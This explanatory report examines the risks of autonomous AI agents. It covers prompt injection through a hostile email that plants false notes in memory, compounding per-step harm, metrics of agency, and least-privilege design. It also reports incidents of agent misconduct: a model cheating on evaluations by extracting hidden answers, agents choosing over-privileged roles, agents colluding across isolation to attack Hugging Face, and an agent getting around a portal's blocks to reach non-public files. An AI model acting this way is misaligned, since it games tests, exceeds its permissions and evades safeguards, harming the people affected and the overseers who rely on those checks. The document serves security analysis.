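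In the rows with confirmation on, the user has a chance to stop every theft, but she can't stop the false note or instruction from being saved, because saving it sends nothing and so triggers no prompt. She might refuse to forward ten invoices to a stranger and think the attack is over. A month later, she asks for July's invoice to go to the supplier, and the prompt shows the message she requested with one extra address in the copy line, which is much easier to miss than the original request. Each new invoice gives her another chance to notice the address, but after she has approved it twice, it will probably look familiar.

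The properties also increase each other's risk. If an assistant without memory stops asking for confirmation, each hostile email exposes the user to one theft. If an assistant that asks for confirmation gains memory, a hostile email can lead to later attempts too, but the user can still catch them. An assistant with memory and no confirmation can send her invoices to a stranger for months without her seeing it. A company that assesses the two changes separately, perhaps a year apart, could find each one acceptable and never assess the combination.

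An assistant with both memory and self-learning may hold the false rule in two places, as a note in memory and as a learned instruction. If the user deletes the note, the instruction still applies, and the assistant may write a new note based on it.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, draws the opposite lesson about self-learning. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to repair itself, and that restricting agents makes them less able to find and close their own security gaps. Version D could learn from the user's complaint about a leaked invoice and rewrite its instructions to forbid unknown addresses, but the attacker's email got into those instructions through the same ability. Self-repair also requires a sign that something is wrong, so the system can't repair itself after a theft that nobody notices. Maccherone's argument is stronger for failures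 that show up quickly, such as crashes.

### Small risks over many steps

An agent that rarely does anything harmful can still be likely to do so eventually, because it takes so many steps. If each step has a probability p of causing harm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.1% per step, an illustrative figure that no study measured. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer who stops a share c of the harmful acts reduces p to p(1 − c). For c, the table uses the shares of dangerous commands that human testers and an automated reviewer stopped in Anthropic's study.

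| Reviewer | Harm per step | At least one harmful act in 1,000 steps | Average number of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 63% | 1.00 |
| Stops 13.6% | 0.0864% | 58% | 0.86 |
| Stops 89% | 0.011% | 10% | 0.11 |

The weaker reviewer hardly changes the outcome. The stronger one makes a large difference to a single run of 1,000 steps, but a user whose assistant completes ten such runs would be back at about 67%.

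The same hostile email, bad note or misunderstanding can affect many steps, so real steps are not independent. Suppose the assistant does no harm in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth something misleads it and 1% of its steps are harmful. The average is still 0.1% per step, but the chance that a run contains any harm falls from 63% to about 10%. A run that does go wrong contains about ten harmful steps.

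In this case, the reviewer still stops 89% of harmful acts on average, but it lowers the share of runs with at least one harmful act only from 10% to 6.7%, because a bad run gives the assistant many chances to get one through. The reviewer's errors may also be related. If it fails to recognize one kind of attack, it will probably miss the next attempt of the same kind, and an attacker who discovers this can keep using that kind of attack.

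The same formula applies to memory, with sessions in place of steps. If a false note has a 2% chance of causing harm in each session, the chance of harm over 30 sessions is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. In version C, the false information could have caused harm in only one session.

Independence is even more doubtful here, because the same model reads the same note in every session. At the extreme, 2% of false notes might mislead the assistant every time and the other 98% never. The chance of any harm would then be only 2%, but a user with a harmful note would be harmed in all 30 sessions. The average number of harmful sessions is 0.6 whether or not the sessions are independent. Most false notes probably fall between these two cases, doing harm whenever a particular subject comes up.

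Self-learning could also make the risk grow. If the assistant treats each uneventful session as evidence that the note is reliable, the 2% risk might rise by 0.2 percentage points a session, reaching 7.8% by the thirtieth. The chance of harm over the 30 sessions would then be about 78% instead of 45%. If the risk stays at 2% and the user finds and deletes the note after ten sessions, the chance of harm is about 18%.

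## Measuring agency

The chance that an agent eventually does harm depends on how many steps it takes, how often anyone checks them and how capable it is. Researchers have published figures on all of these, and people often quote the figures as if they all measured how autonomous agents have become. In fact they answer four different questions:

| Question | Method | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
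| What could the system do alone? | Time horizon | How long a person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time |
| What may it do? | Code inspection | How few restrictions its developers built in |
| What does it do in use? | Usage records | For example, how long it works before it stops |
| How goal-directed is it? | Comparison with a goal | How much better than chance the goal predicts its choices |

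### What a system could do alone

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. "Length" here means how long a human expert would take. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then gives the model six attempts at each task, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

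P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, meaning the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. Someone who needs work done reliably should therefore consider a task length much shorter than h.

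Success rates also vary a lot around the average, even between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success on most individual tasks of about that length was far from one half. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

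The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR warns that most jobs are messier, and that its human testers start with as little background on a task as a new hire would. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle work that depends on context, such as a user's correspondence with a supplier she has known for ten years.

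### Three answers from one test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

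| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the second interval is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

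How to score a stolen answer depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants working software should count it as a failure, while one worried about what the model might do inside its network has reason to treat the theft as an ability. Even then, 270 hours would be misleading, because finding the answer to a long task may take far less skill than doing the task.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

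Long horizons are hard to measure even when a model doesn't cheat. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so a few tasks strongly influence the result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgment, so no single time horizon could summarize both results. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also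 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What a system may do

A developer's decisions about permissions and supervision are often visible in the scaffold's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose reading that code instead of running the agent. Reading the code costs less and can't cause harm. They tried this on AutoGen, a popular software framework for building agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. The table shows the lower and higher levels for each attribute and how much the raters agreed.

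| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and its own machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (how agents take turns) | Fixed in advance | No limit on exchanges | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
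| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

To rate human involvement, the raters mostly had to find one setting, which controls whether an agent waits for human input always, only before it finishes, or never. Versions B and C of the email assistant differ in a similar setting, so an inspector could tell them apart without sending an email.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, meaning that their agents never consulted the user, and eight received the highest rating for actions. Agreement between the raters across all five attributes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

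Agreement was lowest on actions, which strongly affect how much damage an agent can cause. Developers often write their own tools or add other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do. Someone inspecting an email assistant would have the same problem if a tool called "update_contact" could also send messages.

An agent's human-input setting can also be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to always ask for human input may still continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. It would then keep working while the user was at lunch, without confirmation. In some applications, one agent consults the user while the agents that carry out the work never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may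 depend on which kinds of action require approval, and a three-level rating can't capture that.

The ratings do not depend on how good the model is. An agent that can run any code without asking anyone may still be unable to write a working program.

### What a system does in use

Usage records show what people let agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured each "turn", the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

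The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

Experienced users supervised the agent differently from new ones:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
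|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This explanation fits both rows, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would raise the share of sessions without manual approval even if nobody changed their habits. The study also predates the change that made auto mode the default, so that share now partly reflects Anthropic's choice of default.

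Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Questions and interruptions both shorten turns, so a short turn may mean that the user intervened or that the agent was unsure.

For agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls. It used Claude to classify almost a million of them. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, but the true share is probably lower because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible; Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Version C of the email assistant does little besides send such emails, so these reassuring averages don't apply to it.

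Another way to measure use is to count decisions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the important decisions in each, and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12, so how autonomously an agent acts depends partly on who is using it.

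### The gap between possible and exercised autonomy

Anthropic argues in its February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in practice lasted about 42 minutes.

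Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because the five hours are how long a person would take and the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran. The difference is large enough to undermine the contrast, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so some of the longest turns may already be about as demanding as the tasks in METR's figure.

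The median turn of 45 seconds is no better as evidence of unused abilities, because people often want something small. A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes, so users may have good reason to keep the agent to shorter tasks, which it completes more reliably.

Anthropic has better evidence of an overhang. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were learning to hand over more. Inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged both difficulty and success, and the models improved over those months. An overhang still seems likely, at least in programming, but nobody has measured its size.

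Newer figures from OpenAI suggest that benchmarks can exaggerate agency. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. METR's strictest estimate of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol can handle is 11.3 hours, and a model with that estimate should have higher success rates in both ranges. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam concludes that METR's measure greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

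That conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI's figures don't come from a controlled test either. Its staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that they may have changed the mix as the models improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models, so the average could change just because staff delegated more of one and less of the other.

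### How goal-directed its behaviour is

Tests of whether something is an agent often depend on whether a goal explains its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a quantity. The measure compares a system's behaviour with that expected of a hypothetical decision-maker that pursues a given goal to some degree but is otherwise as random as possible, hence the "maximum entropy" in the measure's name.

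For a single choice among n actions, the measure in bits comes to

G = max over β of E[log₂ p_β(a)] + log₂ n

where p_β(a) is proportional to exp(β × U(a)). U(a) is how well action a serves the goal, and β is how strongly the hypothetical decision-maker pursues it. E is the average over the actions that the real system takes. The formula finds the β that predicts those actions best, then measures how much better the prediction is than a random guess.

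Suppose an email assistant can propose Tuesday or Thursday, and its user wants each about half the time. If it proposes the day she wants in 90% of cases, the best β predicts exactly that, and the score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

An assistant that always proposed the right day would score 1 bit, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. An assistant that proposed Thursday every time would also score 0, because it would be right only half the time. But if the goal were "get Thursday", it would score 1 bit, so the score is meaningless without the goal. MacDermott and colleagues can also search a range of possible goals, but for a system that writes free text, even listing the actions and their values would be very hard. They tested the method only in small experiments.

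The measure doesn't show why an assistant gets some choices wrong. It may not be pursuing the goal, or it may have misread a date. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it receives. They first estimated each model's abilities from smaller subtasks. They then set it larger tasks that called for gathering information, thinking hard or carrying out a plan, and compared its results with what those abilities should have allowed. In simplified form:

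goal-directedness = (achieved − chance) / (achievable − chance)

Suppose random choices would earn 20 points and a model's abilities should earn it 80. If the model earns 65, its score is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues evaluated models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that it reflects a general tendency rather than a quirk of one task. The score was also distinct from how well the model performed, and prompts intended to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. But the result depends on the models doing their best on the subtasks. A model that made little effort on any of them would look less capable and more goal-directed than it is.

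The active-inference proposal of 2026 measures something closer to control. Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, which they define as

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

I(A; O) is the mutual information between the agent's action and its next observation, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action always leads to its own distinct observation, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of actions.

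They demonstrated this in a simulated maze where the agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese lies on one side and an electric shock on the other, with equal probability, and the agent can't leave either side once it gets there. The cue reveals where the cheese is. The researchers calculated empowerment from the agent's beliefs:

- At the start, it is 1 bit. Left and right have the same expected results, so the agent effectively has two options.
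- After the cue, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, because all three actions now lead to different results.
- After going left or right first, it is 0, because nothing the agent does will change what it observes.

Wilson and colleagues treat these as intermediate, high and low agency. The results show that information can increase an agent's control, but the researchers set the beliefs by hand in a maze with four possible observations. They also report that in a standard software version of the maze, where the agent also observes its position, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. The empowerment score therefore depends on which observations the researcher includes.

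Empowerment can contradict the maximum entropy measure. If an agent always visits the cue and then the cheese, its goal predicts its behaviour perfectly, so it should score very high for goal-directedness. But Wilson and colleagues point out that its empowerment would be 0 if they counted only the actions its preferences allow, because it would never choose anything else, so they count everything the agent could do, whatever it wants.

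### Why the measures disagree

Some disagreements come from comparing different quantities, such as human working time and the agent's running time. Permission settings also may not match how closely a user supervises an agent. A user may turn on automatic approval and still watch every command, or keep manual approval and click "yes" without reading. Judging from the code, the agent with manual approval would seem to have less autonomy, although in practice it may be able to run any command.

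The scaffold can change the results even when the model stays the same. METR tests a new model on a small set of tasks and picks a scaffold that suits it, so a time horizon describes a model and a scaffold together. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* examined how well models do when they can't write out their reasoning before answering. Models like GPT-5.5 then had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, far shorter than METR's figures. The tasks came from 43 other benchmarks, though, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. METR also thinks the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

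Models may notice that they are being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test might behave more carefully than it would in real use, or it might look for weaknesses in the scoring. Usage records avoid part of this problem, but they can include tests that look like real work. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions in its February data came from security evaluations.

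All of these methods can also miss what agents do together. Suppose a company divides the email assistant into three agents. The first reads mail from strangers but can't open invoices or send anything. The second can open invoices but never sees outside mail, and the third sends whatever the other two give it. An inspector who rated each agent separately would find none that could both receive an attacker's instructions and leak an invoice, even though the three together can.

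The number of agents also matters. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but a thousand agents sending fraudulent emails could do a lot of harm without any of them completing a long task. At OpenAI, according to the Russian report, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October. Neither a time horizon nor the length of a turn measures how much work agents do in parallel. If the agents keep notes, even an accurate score may be out of date because they have since learned something new.

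### Two assistants in a different order

Suppose one company runs version B, which asks before it sends, on a strong model, and another runs version C, which never asks, on a weak model. B spends 40 minutes at a time preparing complicated replies. C's owner uses it only to acknowledge deliveries, which takes a few seconds each time. In a test of goal-directedness, each assistant must pick the one right response out of ten, so random guessing would score 10%. The figures are invented, but the calculations follow the methods above.

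| Measure | B on a strong model | C on a weak model | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 10 hours | 10 minutes | B |
| Human involvement in the code | Always asks before sending | Never asks | C |
| Typical turn in use | 40 minutes | 5 seconds | B |
| Right responses that its abilities allow | 90% | 40% | B |
| Right responses it actually picks | 58% | 37% | B |
| Share of its abilities used for the goal | 0.6 | 0.9 | C |
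| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | 1.01 bits | 0.37 bits | B |

The measures in the last two rows are both meant to capture goal-directedness, but they rank the assistants in opposite orders. C uses nearly all of its limited abilities, so it does better on Everitt and colleagues' ratio. B picks the right response more often, so the goal predicts its choices better.

A buyer who wants difficult letters written should start with the time horizon and the share of right responses. Someone worried about a hostile email should look first at the setting that lets C send without asking, even though C is weaker by most of these measures. If B's owner turns off its confirmation step, B's rating for human involvement will immediately match C's, but its time horizon will stay at ten hours. Usage records will show only later whether the owner still reads what B sends.

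## Setting limits on agency

Least privilege is a long-standing rule for limiting what a program can do. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is a permission, such as the right to read a folder. Least privilege limits the damage from mistakes but doesn't prevent them. For example, an email assistant that can open only the suppliers' folder can't leak payroll records, even if it misreads a message.

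The rule is easiest to follow when someone knows in advance what the job needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of Android, which limits each app's access to the phone's files. The developer of a torch app knows that it will never need the user's photos. But nobody knows in advance which contracts an email assistant will have to open, because that depends on who writes to it. Researchers can already enforce detailed policies on agents whose tools have clear meanings, but according to the paper, specifying the right policy is still an unsolved problem. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict, since the same mouse click can open a message or delete it.

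### From least privilege to least agency

OWASP's list of risks for AI agents adds a second principle, "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It is the remedy for what OWASP calls excessive agency.

Versions B and C of the email assistant can search the same mailbox and send from the same account, so a reviewer who checked only their privileges would treat them alike. Least agency also requires a reason for letting the assistant use those privileges without the user's approval. There is good reason to let it acknowledge deliveries on its own, because the user would save no time if she had to approve every thank-you note. There is much less reason to let it accept a new price.

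People easily confuse least agency with least privilege. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against unwanted bots, explains least agency in *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) as giving agents no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. But its example, a price-comparison agent that doesn't need permission to edit account details, is ordinary least privilege. Least agency is also harder to apply. An administrator can list an assistant's permissions and remove the ones it never uses, but autonomy has no agreed scale on which to find a minimum. Least agency works best when applied to one kind of action at a time.

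*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a more flexible form of least privilege, which ties permissions to an agent's current task instead of to the agent and adjusts them as the task changes. Version C has permission to send mail all day, although it needs that permission for only a few seconds at a time. Under this approach, C might get the right to write to one supplier when that supplier's message arrives and lose it once they have settled the date.

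*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) goes into more detail, distinguishing five levels at which to apply least privilege. For the email assistant, they could work like this:

- Tool inventory: the model sees the calendar and mail tools, but not the one for payments.
- Invocation: it can't use the send tool while it is still looking up the contract.
- Arguments: it can send only to the supplier who wrote.
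- Data: the contract search returns the clause on rescheduling, not the whole contract.
- Delegation: if it hands the calendar lookup to a second agent, that agent gets the calendar and nothing else.

Someone still has to set these limits for every task. The PAuth system tries to derive permissions from the user's request in ordinary language, but requests can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. Narrow limits also block legitimate work, so the paper recommends judging them by their false refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

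### Six kinds of limit

A developer can limit more than permissions. For each kind of limit, the table gives an example for the email assistant and one way the user could still get a result she didn't want, even if the limit held perfectly.

| Limit on | Example | How it can miss the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Only mail search, calendar and sending | Sending mail is enough to cancel a contract |
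| Permissions | Access to the suppliers' folder only | Someone files a salary list there by mistake |
| Effects | No invoice leaves the company | The assistant copies the figures into an ordinary reply |
| Time | Each session ends after 20 minutes | A harmful email takes a second |
| Spending | No order above €500 | It places ten orders of €400 |
| Unreviewed steps | The user looks in after every 20 actions | The third action is the harmful one |

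A limit on effects comes closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to enforce because the scaffold has to predict what an action will do. Limits on minutes, euros or steps are easier to enforce because any program can count them. They also work against dangers that nobody foresaw, so they are a good defence against an agent that keeps repeating a mistake.

Limits can also become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against checking permissions only when a system starts up. If permissions aren't checked again at each use, an attacker can exploit an old approval. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because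 the system still relies on permissions it checked at startup.

### General tools

Limiting an agent's tools is less effective when a single tool can do many things, as programmers' tools often can. The shell, which runs typed commands, can start any other program on the computer, and an interpreter such as Python runs whatever code it is given. An agent with permission to run Python can delete files or send data over the network without a separate tool for either.

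Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Among all active command-line users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that allowed nearly as much. So about 97% of the people who wrote a rule allowed almost everything. Some may have known this, but a rule for Python looks much narrower than a rule for everything, and a user who only wanted to stop approving test runs could easily miss how much it allows.

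In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, since they would let commands skip the automated review. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic has in effect decided that these rules don't reliably reflect what the people who wrote them want.

The email assistant has no shell, but its send tool is more general than it looks. The assistant can use it to order goods, end a contract, admit liability or reveal a password. Restricting the recipients reduces some of these risks, but the assistant could still promise an approved supplier the wrong price.

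### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A series of actions can break a rule that no single action breaks. In one case, a hidden instruction led an agent to put raw invoice data into an innocently named report. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words the input so that the agent treats current records as old and deletes them. The agent then emails the summary and the affected data outside the organization, using a tool it is also allowed to use, and each step stays within policy.

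An agent can leak confidential information even without an attacker. Suppose version C is allowed to read every supplier's contract and write to every supplier. One supplier asks why its offer was too high, and C answers that a competitor charges €4.10 per unit. C had permission to read the competitor's contract and to answer the question, but the price was confidential.

One remedy is to make later permissions depend on earlier actions. Once C has read one supplier's contract, the scaffold could stop it from writing to any other supplier in that session. This would have protected the price, but it would also prevent C from reading two offers and then asking the cheaper supplier for a delivery date.

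*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this kind of risk. It adds the case of an agent that has no access to payroll data but can approve other people's requests for access. A review of the agent's own access would reveal no problem, even though anyone who deceives the agent could get into the payroll.

### Permitted actions that nobody requested

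An agent can also use its permissions to do something outside the request. The guidance from the five countries' agencies gives the example of an agent that must maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Its permissions allow this, and the updates do cause downtime.

Anthropic describes two cases from its staff's work. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. That role would have let her read the data, but it would also have given her much more access than she had requested. The automated reviewer stopped both actions.

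Such choices seem to be common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. The paper attributes this to systems that enforce privilege only when an action runs and don't represent it while the agent plans. For the planner, the administrator role and the read-only role both work, and the more powerful one is less likely to fail later.

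One way to limit an agent is to penalize its planner for choosing more privileged tools. If the penalty rose with each tool's privileges, the agent would use the administrator role only when no less privileged tool worked. But it may still use that role when it can't finish its task any other way, so a role that must never be available needs a firm prohibition in the scaffold.

### The confused deputy

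In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a program that used its authority for the wrong party. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

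The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the user didn't. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it acted for two parties and had no way to distinguish the authority it got from each. The system had authorized it to write statistics, and the user had asked it to write debugging output. When it opened the billing file, the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

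An email assistant makes the same mistake when it forwards invoices from the user's mailbox at the request of a supplier who has no access to that mailbox. The agencies' guidance describes a larger hypothetical case, in which an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. Because a trusted agent did this, the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to discover.

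Hardy's remedy was an object called a capability, which combines a file's name with the right to use the file. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler couldn't overwrite that file by mistake.

The email assistant could work in a similar way. While handling the supplier's message, it would have only the rights the user attached to that correspondence, perhaps to read the supplier's contract and send a reply. The message could still mislead the assistant about dates or prices, but couldn't get it to open other people's invoices. But an assistant is often useful because it combines sources. If the supplier asks for Thursday and the answer depends on when another supplier's truck is coming, someone has to give the assistant the right to check that too.

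### Whether a right can leak

Before switching on a set of agents, an administrator might want to know whether any sequence of permitted actions could give one of them a right it shouldn't have. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine this for every permission system.

They represented permissions as a table, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file), and the subject's rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks for certain rights, then carries out basic operations that add or remove a right, or create or delete a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

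The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. The rights in the cells serve as the program's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and creating new subjects and objects adds memory as needed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that detected every possible leak could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

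This doesn't mean that nobody can show a particular system to be safe. It means that no single method works for all of them, and restricted systems can avoid the problem. If no command creates subjects or objects, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible states. With three agents, four folders, and the rights to read and write, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 entries that can be on or off, and so

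2²⁴ = 16,777,216

possible tables. A computer can follow every path through them. The number doubles with each extra entry, so checking a large system may take far too long, but the answer exists and a program can find it in principle. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation, because a command then can't create an object and connect it to the others in the same step, as the imitation of a computer requires.

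Version C, with its fixed tools and single mailbox, is a restricted system of this kind as long as it can't grant access to anyone. Systems whose agents create other agents and pass rights to them are closer to the general case. According to the agencies' guidance, some agents already create sub-agents for parts of a task. A developer who wants a definite answer can fix the number of agents in advance or forbid them to pass on rights.

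Sotiropoulos gives an example of a leak through delegation. A coding assistant holds a password-like token that gives it extensive control over a company's code. When it hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges, it accidentally passes on the token too. An attacker then persuades the coordinating agent to make private code public.

Even a perfect check for leaked rights would not detect leaked information, because one agent can tell another what an invoice contains without passing on the right to read it.

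### Two failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The models in the test included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

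METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August too. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, more than stealing the answers.

OpenAI relied on isolation to limit the effects of the agents' actions. Restricting their tools would have defeated the purpose, since a test of hacking ability has to let the agents attack something. The limit therefore depended on keeping the attacks inside the test, which failed. The agents' isolation from one another also failed, so any assessment that treated them as 1,200 separate agents underestimated what they could do. A cap on each agent's steps would not have helped much against 700 agents that shared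 their results.

The other case began a few weeks earlier, on June 18, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and that the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

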